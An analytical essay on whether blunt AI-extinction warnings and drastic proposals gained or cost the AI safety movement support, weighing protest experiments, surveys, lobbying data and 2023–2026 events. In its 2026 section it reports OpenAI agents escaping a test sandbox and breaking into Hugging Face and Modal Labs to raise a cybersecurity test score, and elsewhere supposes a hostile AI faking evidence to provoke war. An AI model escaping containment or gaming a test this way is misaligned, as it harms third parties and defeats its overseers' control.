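Two of the same researchers had earlier found that extreme protests reduced support for the protesters' own cause. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Trump. In all six, people supported a movement less after reading about its more extreme protests, and in five they also supported its central cause less. Even sympathisers reacted this way. According to *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (Dolan, 2020), the experiments had 3,399 participants in total, and the behaviours tested included inflammatory rhetoric, blocking roads and vandalism.

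Washington Examiner's *The Activist's Dilemma* describes the test of rhetoric, which comes from an earlier version of the research. People read a news article about a Black Lives Matter march, either with or without a chant about frying police officers like bacon. Those who did not see the chant supported the movement more. This experiment comes closest to testing provocative statements, since only the words differed. But the chant expressed a wish to see people killed, and marchers shouted it in the street, while Yudkowsky proposed a policy for governments in a magazine and called it a last resort. I would expect his words to have a smaller effect than the chant, and versions of his proposal in which he wants to bomb people to have perhaps a similar one.

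In the same research, participants who read about protesters blocking traffic near a Trump rally ended up supporting Trump more. This backlash matters for AI because people moved towards the other side and didn't merely lose interest. However, the blockade caused it, rather than anything the protesters said.

Other studies have not always found a loss of support for the cause. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, radical tactics did not reduce support for climate policies or for animal rights more broadly. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers two studies in which disruptive protest damaged the activists' image but, as far as the researchers could tell, not support for climate action. One had only 178 participants, all Australian psychology students, so it could easily have missed a small loss of support. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch,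 Bellm and colleagues, tested fake newspaper articles about a campus food protest in Britain (485 people) and an anti-fracking movement in the United States (455 people), and found different results for each.

So the experiments agree that radicals make themselves unpopular, and disagree about whether they harm anyone else.

Activists are poor judges of whether provocative statements raise opposition. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a pilot survey of 121 activists. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme protest, and they believed it would increase popular support. An AI risk advocate's impression that a shocking statement was well received is therefore weak evidence without data, as is an opponent's impression that it was a disaster.

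James Ozden, founder of the research group Social Change Lab, has a more general objection to these experiments in *Feinberg et al., 2020*. He points out that everyone in an experiment reads about the protest, whether it is radical or moderate, but outside the laboratory far more people hear about the radical one. An experiment can show that an extreme statement makes each reader a little less sympathetic, but it leaves out everyone who would never have heard of the issue otherwise.

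### A week of roadblocks

In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab was able to study the protests because the group had shared its dates in advance. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people just before and just after the protests. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the results in Nature Sustainability in 2024.

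The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) presents this as two million extra supporters. The Fund pays for protests of this kind, and this is a generous estimate of their effect because a UN climate summit was also in the news during the same fortnight.

The researchers tried to separate the two by looking at individuals. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. According to Social Change Lab, each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would account for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support. Even if the link is entirely causal, the protests explain about a third of the increase, or roughly one percentage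 point of the 3.3.

In the same data, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly lower support for climate policies, though the link was weak enough to be chance. It seemed to come from people who initially had little sympathy for Friends of the Earth. Among sympathisers, greater awareness was associated with higher support. Social Change Lab had found no loss of support for climate policies in three earlier surveys, of about 2,000 people each, around protests that April.

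By 2022 British people had been hearing about climate change for decades, and most had an opinion about it. In 2023 extinction from AI was still a new subject to many people, and a shocking statement might do more damage, or more good, when it is the first thing someone hears about a subject.

### Experiments with AI warnings

The largest experiments on warnings about AI tested a different accusation, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain, for three online experiments in the first half of 2024. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI threatening humanity's existence, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits,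 while a control group read none.

The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. All the groups still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

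This is good evidence against the claim that warnings of extinction use up the public's capacity for worry, but something similar could still be true of institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which are limited in a way that an individual's concern may not be.

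The headlines were also fairly ordinary journalism, and none of the three experiments was designed to test how people react to demands for airstrikes or prison terms. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants about AI governance and whether they would support a petition for responsible AI development. But their article reports only how capable people thought AI was of causing various outcomes, and how likely and serious they thought those outcomes were. The data are public, so somebody could check whether the existential headlines made people more or less willing to support regulation.

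Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children performed best. They argue that people become defensive when reminded of death, and suggest that a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch people's attention but that most will then dismiss it. The result helps in choosing between messages, but the message that came last could still have had a positive effect. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise people around everyday harms, so the result suits its strategy.

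In March 2026, organisers of a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book surveyed the audience before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 89 people who answered both times. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

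So the most uncompromising version of the argument did not repel these newcomers. But they had chosen to attend, and anyone annoyed enough to leave early would not be among the 89. They also heard a two-sided conversation that included the reasoning, whereas most people encounter the book as a title or a joke. The share who thought AI risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of two or three people.

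Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that the order of topics matters. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The message that worked with all of them started with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then discussed the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, and only then turned to future catastrophes. Focus groups are small and have no control group, but these at least show that a speaker can mention catastrophe to conservatives without alienating them.

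### Researchers and legislators

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about the long-term effects of AI in 2022 and again in late 2023, before and after the March 2023 Time article. The researchers' median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similar disaster was 5% both times. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority was 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Fewer than one in five of the researchers contacted replied, and those disgusted by the article may have been especially likely to ignore the survey. Still, a collapse in sympathy would probably have shown up in the results.

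The best-known sceptics had made up their minds long before the provocative statements. In 2015 Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and e/acc began in 2022. Open-source developers may be different, since some became opponents when groups proposed limits that would have covered their own models. They objected to the proposals themselves, so softer language would not have satisfied them.

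The evidence on politicians comes from votes and letters. California's Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 nearly 14 months after the Time article, although one of the bill's sponsors was a group that warns of extinction. Few of those senators can have worried that supporting the bill would associate them with lunatics. Opposition grew over the summer, but the letters and statements described earlier were mostly about costs and competition, and Newsom did not mention extremism in his veto message. An exception was the essay in which a lobbyist for the other side called the Center for AI Safety an extremist organization.

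Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who opposed the bill, came closer to blaming the advocates' message. She repeated the distraction argument, complaining that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. The movement's focus on extinction therefore hurt it with at least one influential legislator, but she was objecting to the bill's subject, and her objection didn't depend on a provocative quotation.

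The letters are an imperfect guide to opponents' motives. A legislator who privately thought the bill's sponsors were cranks would probably still write about start-ups, because that argument offends fewer people. The letters therefore show which arguments opponents expected to work in public, but opponents could have told Newsom something quite different in private.

### Lobbying

Lobbying on AI grew sharply after the Time article. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 158 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2022, more than 450 in 2023 and about 650 in 2024. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024.

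The timing of this growth doesn't show that the article raised opposition. The totals include organisations that wanted more regulation, and many companies were lobbying for contracts, subsidies or copyright rules. Disclosure forms list the bills and agencies that a lobbyist worked on, but not the reason. AI investment also boomed in those years, which gave far more companies commercial interests to protect.

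Opposition groups appeared closer in time to legislative events than to the provocative statements. Alliance for the Future was active in 2024, while SB 1047 was before the legislature. Leading the Future started in August 2025, two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act and weeks after the US Senate refused to block state AI laws. Yudkowsky's airstrike passage was more than two years old by then, which suggests that investors were not reacting mainly to his words.

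The statements may still have caused some of the lobbying indirectly, by helping to produce the bills that companies lobbied against. But an advocate can't get a law passed without provoking the companies it restricts, so a politely worded campaign for the same law would have faced that opposition too.

Lobbying may matter more than anything the polls measure. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. AI was such an issue for most of the period since 2023. If the airstrike passage persuaded a few rich investors that AI risk advocates were dangerous, that could have hurt their movement more than a five-point fall in public support, and no dataset would show it.

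### An experiment that could settle part of it

Measuring the effect on the public would be fairly easy. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of four texts, then show everyone the same summary of a modest bill with duties like those in SB 53 and ask whether they supported it.

| What the group reads | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A neutral article about AI | Shows support without any provocation |
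| Yudkowsky's proposals, with their conditions | Measures the effect of the statement itself |
| An opponent's version, such as Andreessen's | Shows what the distortion adds |
| An opponent's attack on regulation that quotes no advocate | Shows what opponents could achieve anyway |

The last group may be the most important, though a simpler design would leave it out. Comparing the opponent's version with the neutral article would show that the attack lowers support, but not that Yudkowsky's statement made the attack possible. If an attack about start-ups and China lowers support just as much, the statement did little extra damage, because opponents would have had an equally effective attack without it.

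The sample would have to be large. If 65% of people support the bill after reading the neutral article, researchers would need about 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of three points. They should also survey the same people again after a few weeks, since a reaction that fades in a day won't affect an election. Social Change Lab lost almost a fifth of its participants between two surveys, so the researchers would need to start with about 5,000 per group, or 20,000 in all, about twice as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

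Another variation would test the warning from Simpson and colleagues. Half of each group would learn that the bill's sponsors had publicly rejected airstrikes, and the other half would read an opponent's claim that the sponsors and Yudkowsky belonged to the same movement. If support fell only among those who read the opponent's claim, moderate groups could easily limit the damage by publicly rejecting airstrikes.

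To estimate the national effect, researchers would also need to know how many people have seen each version. If the opponent's version lowered support by three points among readers, and a fifth of voters had read it, support among all voters would fall by 0.6 points.

Politicians are much harder to study this way. The United States has about 7,400 state legislators. If a tenth of them took part, each of the four groups would have about 185 members, and the experiment could reliably detect only shifts of around 15 points or more.

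## What did provocative statements gain, and how can the gain be weighed against the cost?

A statement can lose a movement some supporters and still be worth making if officials would otherwise have ignored the subject. Defenders of blunt warnings say this happened in 2023, when discussion of human extinction from AI moved within months from online forums to the speeches of heads of government. But Yudkowsky's article in Time was only one of several very different warnings that appeared that spring.

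### The warnings of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter and the Time article came out within days of each other in late March. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* says more than 30,000 experts signed the letter. Anyone could sign online, so "experts" is too generous, but the early signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

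On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had not signed the pause letter. He had long thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, but said recent language models had changed his mind.

When Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman's 2015 warning about the threat to humanity's existence back to him. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman said the pause letter's framing was wrong, but that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months.

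On 24 May Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. Six days later the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the same three companies signed it. In early June Sunak announced a summit on AI safety, and in November 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed at Bletchley Park that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm.

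### What officials quoted

Officials' later statements are more useful than counts of news stories, which can't separate the effect of the pause letter from that of the Time article. The two appeared in the same week, and reporters often covered them together, as Peter Doocy did at the White House. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the one-sentence statement to the European Parliament in September 2023, and Sunak quoted it in a speech the week before his summit. Neither quoted the Time article. The article's best-known moment in government is still Doocy's question, which made people laugh.

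Politicians might be influenced by an article without admitting it, so their silence about Yudkowsky proves little. The quotations are better evidence that the one-sentence statement reached its intended audience. The statement was alarming but proposed no remedy, so opponents had no call for airstrikes or prison terms to attack. The best-documented gain of 2023 therefore came from a shocking claim by respectable people, and that gain is weak evidence in favor of drastic proposals.

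Even this gain may have been modest. Downing Street had mentioned existential threats before the statement came out, and in April the government had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. The statement probably gave Sunak an authority to cite for something he already wanted to do, which can still be valuable. A commenter who sometimes talks to policymakers wrote under Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that politicians know they can't judge what is important, and that credible public signals give them cover to act.

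Officials may also attribute their concern about AI to something other than the advocates. When President Biden signed his executive order that October, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had been alarmed by voice cloning and by fake images of himself. Biden had also watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and Reed said it gave the president plenty more to worry about.

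### Would ChatGPT have been enough?

Advocates had been warning about AI for years before 2023. A contributor to the online discussion *And if it just accelerates the doom, weren't we still doomed?* lists their earlier efforts, including a magazine article, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, appearances on popular podcasts and talks with the British government. None of these led a prime minister to mention extinction in a speech. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people could see for themselves what the technology did.

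People who worked on policy tend to date the debate from ChatGPT's release. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*, Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, said that the same few themes had framed every major conversation about AI governance "since ChatGPT came out in November 2022". She did not say that the release caused these conversations, but few people would have listened to the pause letter if it had appeared a year earlier.

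ChatGPT probably would have put AI on the agenda without the advocates' help, but it is less clear that it would have put extinction there. Blumenthal took a warning about the end of humanity to be about unemployment. China's rules for chatbots, issued in the summer of 2023, dealt mostly with what chatbots were allowed to say. China differs from Britain in too many ways for a fair test, but its response shows that a government could regulate the new products without organising a summit about catastrophe. The advocates' most plausible achievement is influencing which of AI's dangers Western governments discussed.

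### How long did it last?

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy says that after the warnings "we moved on" and started using AI to plan our children's birthday parties. Governments also moved on. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had set up around the time of his summit, became the AI Security Institute. But it kept testing frontier models, so some of what the advocates won in 2023 outlasted the public's interest.

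Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, blames the most extreme advocates for the reversal. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top". He said they sounded religious and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, so a backlash was inevitable and the issue became polarised and gridlocked. His account should be taken more seriously than Andreessen's because he believes in the danger and knows many of the people involved.

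But he offers little evidence for the causal claim. As late as March 2026, Battiston and colleagues were trying to explain why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue among the public. Politicians also had other reasons to focus on AI's opportunities, including a stock market boom and competition with China. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was using "doomerism" as a slur and blaming the backlash on people being too pessimistic.

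Amodei's experience also counts against his argument. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) complains that people accuse Anthropic of "doomerism" even when it argues for well-considered regulation. Johnston thinks that essay probably explains why opponents then turned on METR, even though METR has never proposed bombing anyone. If sober advocates attract the same insult, the radicals can't be the only reason for it.

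### The summer of 2026

Extinction risk returned to the agenda in 2026, but this time the AI companies' own disclosures are an obvious alternative explanation to advocates' provocative statements. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) starts its account on 7 April, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly 20 years. On 4 June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and became the first leading laboratory to call for a way to pause AI development worldwide.

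OpenAI disclosed a worse incident on 21 July. Its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". No advocate's article had ever made him pause training, but he said this breach had forced OpenAI to do so.

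A week later, on 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research and accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said no company or country could realistically slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for setting the pace.

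CNN linked the letter to the previous week's break-ins. The break-ins probably added signatures, but the organisers would have struggled to agree on a text and collect more than a thousand names in seven days. The letter doesn't mention the break-ins, and the main worry in it is automated research.

By a rough count that Mowshowitz quotes, the signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. But senior people signed at a much higher rate, and the organisers seem to have focused on them.

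### Did the laboratories credit the radicals?

akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reproduces the signatures and the public comments that 70 signers added, so readers can check whom they credited. None of the 70 mentions Yudkowsky, MIRI or the letters of 2023. Most write about how fast the models are improving, how much research the models now do themselves, or competition between companies and countries. One Meta engineer cites the attack on Hugging Face as a "clear and undeniable warning sign".

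People don't always name their influences, especially unpopular ones, but some of the links are easy to find. Evan Hubinger, who signed, used to work at MIRI. Another signer, Victoria Krakovna of Google, co-founded the Future of Life Institute. A third, from Meta, compared facing a superintelligence to playing chess: "You will just lose." Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a very similar argument. The movement's ideas clearly reached the laboratories, but many of these people had worked on AI safety for years and hardly needed to learn about it from Time magazine.

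One OpenAI signer called this the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable". The earlier, more drastic demands may have made this letter look moderate, as advocates of a positive radical flank effect would hope, but the earlier letters may equally have put the signer off.

The organisers didn't want to sound like the 2023 campaign. They chose "pace" over "pause" or "stop", and asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz would have liked the letter to mention stopping, but thinks many people would not have signed if it had. Soares called the letter progress but complained that it was "softpedaling". He argued that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapse would close it at once. Despite the careful wording, CNN reported that the signers had urged the government to slow AI development, when they had asked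 only for the means to do so.

### Has the Overton window moved?

Some people in the industry now say in public what only radicals said in 2023. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote under the July letter that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". In September Amodei wrote that "We must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably.

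But the Overton window concerns what politicians can support, and that has changed less evenly. On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree at once on a shared framework for pacing development. In a joint statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they said such coordination was likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their support shows that a slowdown had become respectable among politicians who already favoured regulation. Ten days later the President called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

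OpenAI went further on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Laboratories would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as hard for the model as choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower scores mean better predictions.

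In principle this is more restrictive than the six-month pause proposed in 2023, since the limits have no end date. So far it is much weaker in practice, because OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. Still, it is remarkable that Brockman put his name to any limit, given that he had helped to fund Leading the Future.

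Constantin traces the proposal to the July letter and Altman's September speech at the UN Security Council, not to the campaigners of 2023. OpenAI also had a new reason of its own, because it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after another agent escaped, and said that this came "at a real competitive cost". A company that has just paused alone would naturally want its rivals to pause too the next time. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race down.

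The events of 2026 fit the claim that radicals widened the range of acceptable opinion, but they would look much the same if the radicals had achieved nothing and AI systems had alarmed the companies that built them. The timing favours the second explanation, because three years of drastic proposals had not led the companies to make such statements, which came only after four months of disclosures. The advocates may have helped by supplying an interpretation in advance. Someone who had never heard of AI systems escaping human control might have treated the break-ins as an ordinary software fault.

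### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how a gain in attention might compare with a loss of support. Suppose that a policy becomes law with probability

a × p

where a is the chance that it reaches the political agenda and p is the chance that it passes once it is there. A provocative statement raises a, because people talk about it, and lowers p, because it gives opponents something to quote. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

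| Situation | a | p | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure issue, no statement | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Obscure issue, with the statement | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Prominent issue, no statement | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Prominent issue, with the statement | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

The same loss of support is worth accepting when the issue is obscure but not when it is prominent. The statement produces a net gain only if it multiplies a by more than it divides p. Here it cuts p by a third, so a has to rise by more than half. If a starts at 0.2, it only has to get above 0.3, but if it starts at 0.8, it would have to get above 1.2, which is impossible. With this cut in p, more publicity cannot make up for the loss if a starts above two-thirds.

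This is why provocation may help a campaign early and harm it later. But the early gain may be smaller than it looks, because other events could have produced much of it. If ChatGPT alone would have raised a from 0.2 to 0.35, the statement accounts only for the rise from 0.35 to 0.4. The policy would then have had a chance of 0.35 × 0.3, or about 0.11, without the statement and 0.08 with it, so the statement would have done harm even though it looked like a success.

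The conclusion depends even more on how much the statement lowers p, and a one-third reduction is probably too high an estimate for the general public. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, a radical group's agenda made almost no difference to support for a moderate group. If the statement lowered p only from 0.3 to 0.28, it would help even when the issue was already prominent, since 0.9 × 0.28 is about 0.25. Nobody has measured the reduction among legislators or donors, where it could be larger.

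### What the model leaves out

The model treats each moment separately, but opponents can keep using a quotation for years. Andreessen Horowitz was still promoting Andreessen's 2023 essay in 2026. Suppose that a statement raises the chance of a law from 0.06 to 0.08 while the issue is obscure, and that a few years later an accident raises a to 0.8 regardless of what advocates said earlier. If the statement still holds p at 0.2 instead of 0.3, the chance of a law is then 0.16 instead of 0.24. The advocates would have lost eight percentage points at a more important time, after gaining two earlier.

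Early attention can also have lasting effects, because it brings in money and recruits and may persuade a government to set up an institute like Britain's. If a would have reached only 0.5 without that early work, the later chance of a law would have been 0.15, and the statement would have produced a very small net gain. No one knows which of these scenarios is closer to the truth.

The two probabilities also affect each other. Companies lobby hardest against bills that might pass, so p may fall as soon as a rises, even if advocates speak politely. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face can raise both at once, but a provocative statement is unlikely to.

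Finally, the model covers a single policy, and a statement can help one policy while hurting another. By late 2026 three states had laws on incident reporting, so a shocking statement could draw little more attention to that subject and might still lose votes. A treaty to halt superintelligence was much further from any government's agenda, and its supporters had more to gain from attention. Soares could therefore be right to want blunter language for the policy he cares about, even if the same language would harm a modest bill in a state legislature.

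## Why do people worried about AI disagree about speaking this way in public?

People who agree that AI could kill everyone have argued since 2023 about how bluntly to say so and how much to demand. They disagree partly about honesty and tactics, and partly about the policies themselves.

### The case for candour

Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, and in May 2024 its communications manager explained why it would not. MIRI (2024) wanted to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it. It wanted major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and expected ordinary political bargaining to turn any such law into an ineffective compromise. It believed legislators would pass a strong enough law only if they understood that the alternative was everyone's death, including their children's. MIRI thought a milder message might win their goodwill but could not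 produce that law, and that audiences stop listening when they notice political manoeuvring.

MIRI accepted that some people would take it less seriously or stop inviting it, and said it was very likely making some mistakes. Even MIRI did not always demand everything at once. It also asked for an "off-switch", meaning the agreements, controls and procedures that governments and laboratories would need if they later decided to halt. The laboratories' employees asked for something close to this in July 2026.

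In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy, who runs Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour make a moral argument against a line of reasoning they had often heard. A person would like AI progress to stop but thinks this is infeasible, so they ask for something feasible and keep quiet about the rest because they fear losing influence if they voice an extreme belief. Leahy and Alfour call this lying, because the speaker can predict that it will mislead listeners about what the speaker believes.

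Leahy and Gabe also thought staying quiet was bad strategy, because if most people who want a halt say nothing, the few who speak up look like cranks. The two had often heard that they were in the minority. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. They said many safety researchers praised these policies in public while privately believing that a saner world would stop.

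One reader replied that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide that they'd prefer $20. This is right, and the same is true of anyone who openly supports a second-best policy. But Leahy and Gabe were mainly accusing people of hiding what they'd prefer.

The follow-up, *on lies and liars*, defines a lie as any communication that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about the speaker's beliefs, even if every sentence is true. It allows some lies, such as lying to a murderer who asks where your friend is. The definition can also apply to blunt speakers, such as an advocate who mentions airstrikes without saying that states would carry them out, knowing that listeners will misunderstand.

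Another reason for candour is that private views tend to come out. If reporters discover that the sponsor of a modest reporting law privately wants a worldwide halt, opponents can call the law a first step, with some justification. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, adds that an adviser who talks to a member of Congress only about AI-assisted bioweapons will exasperate that member by coming back a year later to say that everyone is about to die. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which his companions said only that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, starting in as little as three years.

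Holly Elmore of PauseAI argued in 2023 that if safety advocates did not talk to the public, AI companies and politicians would do so instead. But Elmore disagrees with MIRI about half-measures, and calls pause advocacy a strategy that "works at all doses" because a change in public opinion makes lesser safety measures easier to pass too.

### The case for restraint

The best-known argument on the other side concerns power more than tone. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, written while he worked at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its plans tend to increase its own power, whatever its motives. His examples include raising large sums, gaining influence in government and keeping model weights unreleased. Outsiders can't check motives, so they look at who would gain power, and they resist. They would be as suspicious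 of a politely worded proposal for a licensing agency as of a rude one.

Ngo thought avoiding criticism often does more harm than the criticism itself, so advocates should not always try to avoid it. His main advice was to stop trying to "ensure" that AI goes well. Someone who needs a plan to guarantee success has to control everyone who might spoil it. This provokes resistance, which makes even more control seem necessary.

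In the discussion that followed, Ngo suggested as a rule of thumb that a proposal should be useless in perhaps 20% of the scenarios its advocates worry about, or should leave 20% of the work to other people, because covering the last fifth creates disproportionate opposition. Ngo said that advocates who mainly fear large laboratories and governments, for example, should basically ignore open source. One reader objected that the largest supplier of open weights was Meta, a large company rather than a small group of hackers.

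The rule still leaves a high risk by some people's estimates. If a plan works perfectly in four-fifths of the dangerous scenarios and fails in the rest, someone who had estimated a 25% chance of catastrophe would then estimate 5%, and someone who had estimated 90% would then estimate 18%. MIRI would find 18% appalling, but a complete plan that no government adopts would leave the risk at 90%. Ngo's advice therefore depends less on how high the risk is than on whether the narrower plan is easier to pass.

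In the same discussion, Ngo defended his claim that hostility to open source had helped turn e/acc into an organised political force. He thought it was perhaps the biggest factor, because it is easier to form a movement against an enemy. He had seen e/acc flags on which the owners dared the government to come and take their GPUs, and had talked to principled libertarians who were drawn towards the movement by their opposition to SB 1047.

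A reader thought this was extremely likely to have happened anyway, because people who passionately want the fastest possible progress already had a strong reason to fight regulation. Ngo replied that Silicon Valley had quarrelled with the Democrats for a decade before organising against them, so a grievance alone is not enough to make people organise. When asked for more evidence, he wrote that "No legible evidence jumps to mind", though he knew both communities unusually well.

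His testimony is some evidence, but his examples support a broader claim than the one he made. The flags were about chips, not model weights, and people objected to SB 1047 for several reasons besides its effect on open models. The examples suggest that AI regulation gave e/acc an enemy, but they don't show that advocates could have avoided this by leaving open source alone.

### The charge of nuclear brinkmanship

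Another critic objected to the substance of Yudkowsky's proposal in Time rather than its wording. Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after the article appeared, the critic imagined Xi Jinping threatening to bomb Silicon Valley's data centers unless the United States dismantled OpenAI and banned AI research within six months. The critic put the chance that America would comply at under 1%, since giving in would invite another ultimatum. America would more likely hide its data centers and speed up its research. China would then have to back down or risk nuclear war, and neither would make AI safer. A treaty signed by many countries would run into the same problem if a country that stayed out had nuclear weapons.

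The critic also argued that a world frightened enough to risk such a war would have better options, including vast spending on alignment research, sanctions, and cutting a country off from chips. A hostile AI might exploit the policy by faking evidence of a secret cluster and letting the nuclear powers fight over it.

The critic agreed that the plan might make sense for someone who thinks doom is nearly certain. When one reader defended it as ordinary treaty enforcement, another pointed out that most treaties rely on sanctions or the threat that other members will stop complying too, rather than on war.

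The argument about ultimatums is strong when the target is a great power, but weaker when the great powers act together against a small country. Yudkowsky seems to have moved towards the second, easier case. His example in 2023 was Russia, while *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* uses North Korea, warned jointly by the United States and China.

### Can radicals and moderates divide the work?

Perhaps advocates don't all need to speak the same way. MIRI's first reason for bluntness was that many other organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach, leaving no one to speak candidly. Elmore's model was animal advocacy, where one group campaigned against the meat company Tyson Foods while another celebrated its investment in a start-up growing meat without animals. In her experience, radical vegans could make it easier for "the reasonable ones" to gain access to institutions.

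*An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* describes the moderate's job as finding ways for AI companies to reduce risk on a low budget, and getting them to raise that budget a little. Its writer does not necessarily disagree with the radicals.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that this arrangement can work for AI. He accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two as clearly distinct, as the experiments on radical flanks also suggest. But he expects opponents to blame every AI safety group for a protest movement's worst excesses, particularly if the groups and the movement share donors. He wrote that senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching the field's funding and dismissing much of the advice they could trace to its major donors. Opponents had been treating the whole movement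 as one group since 2023.

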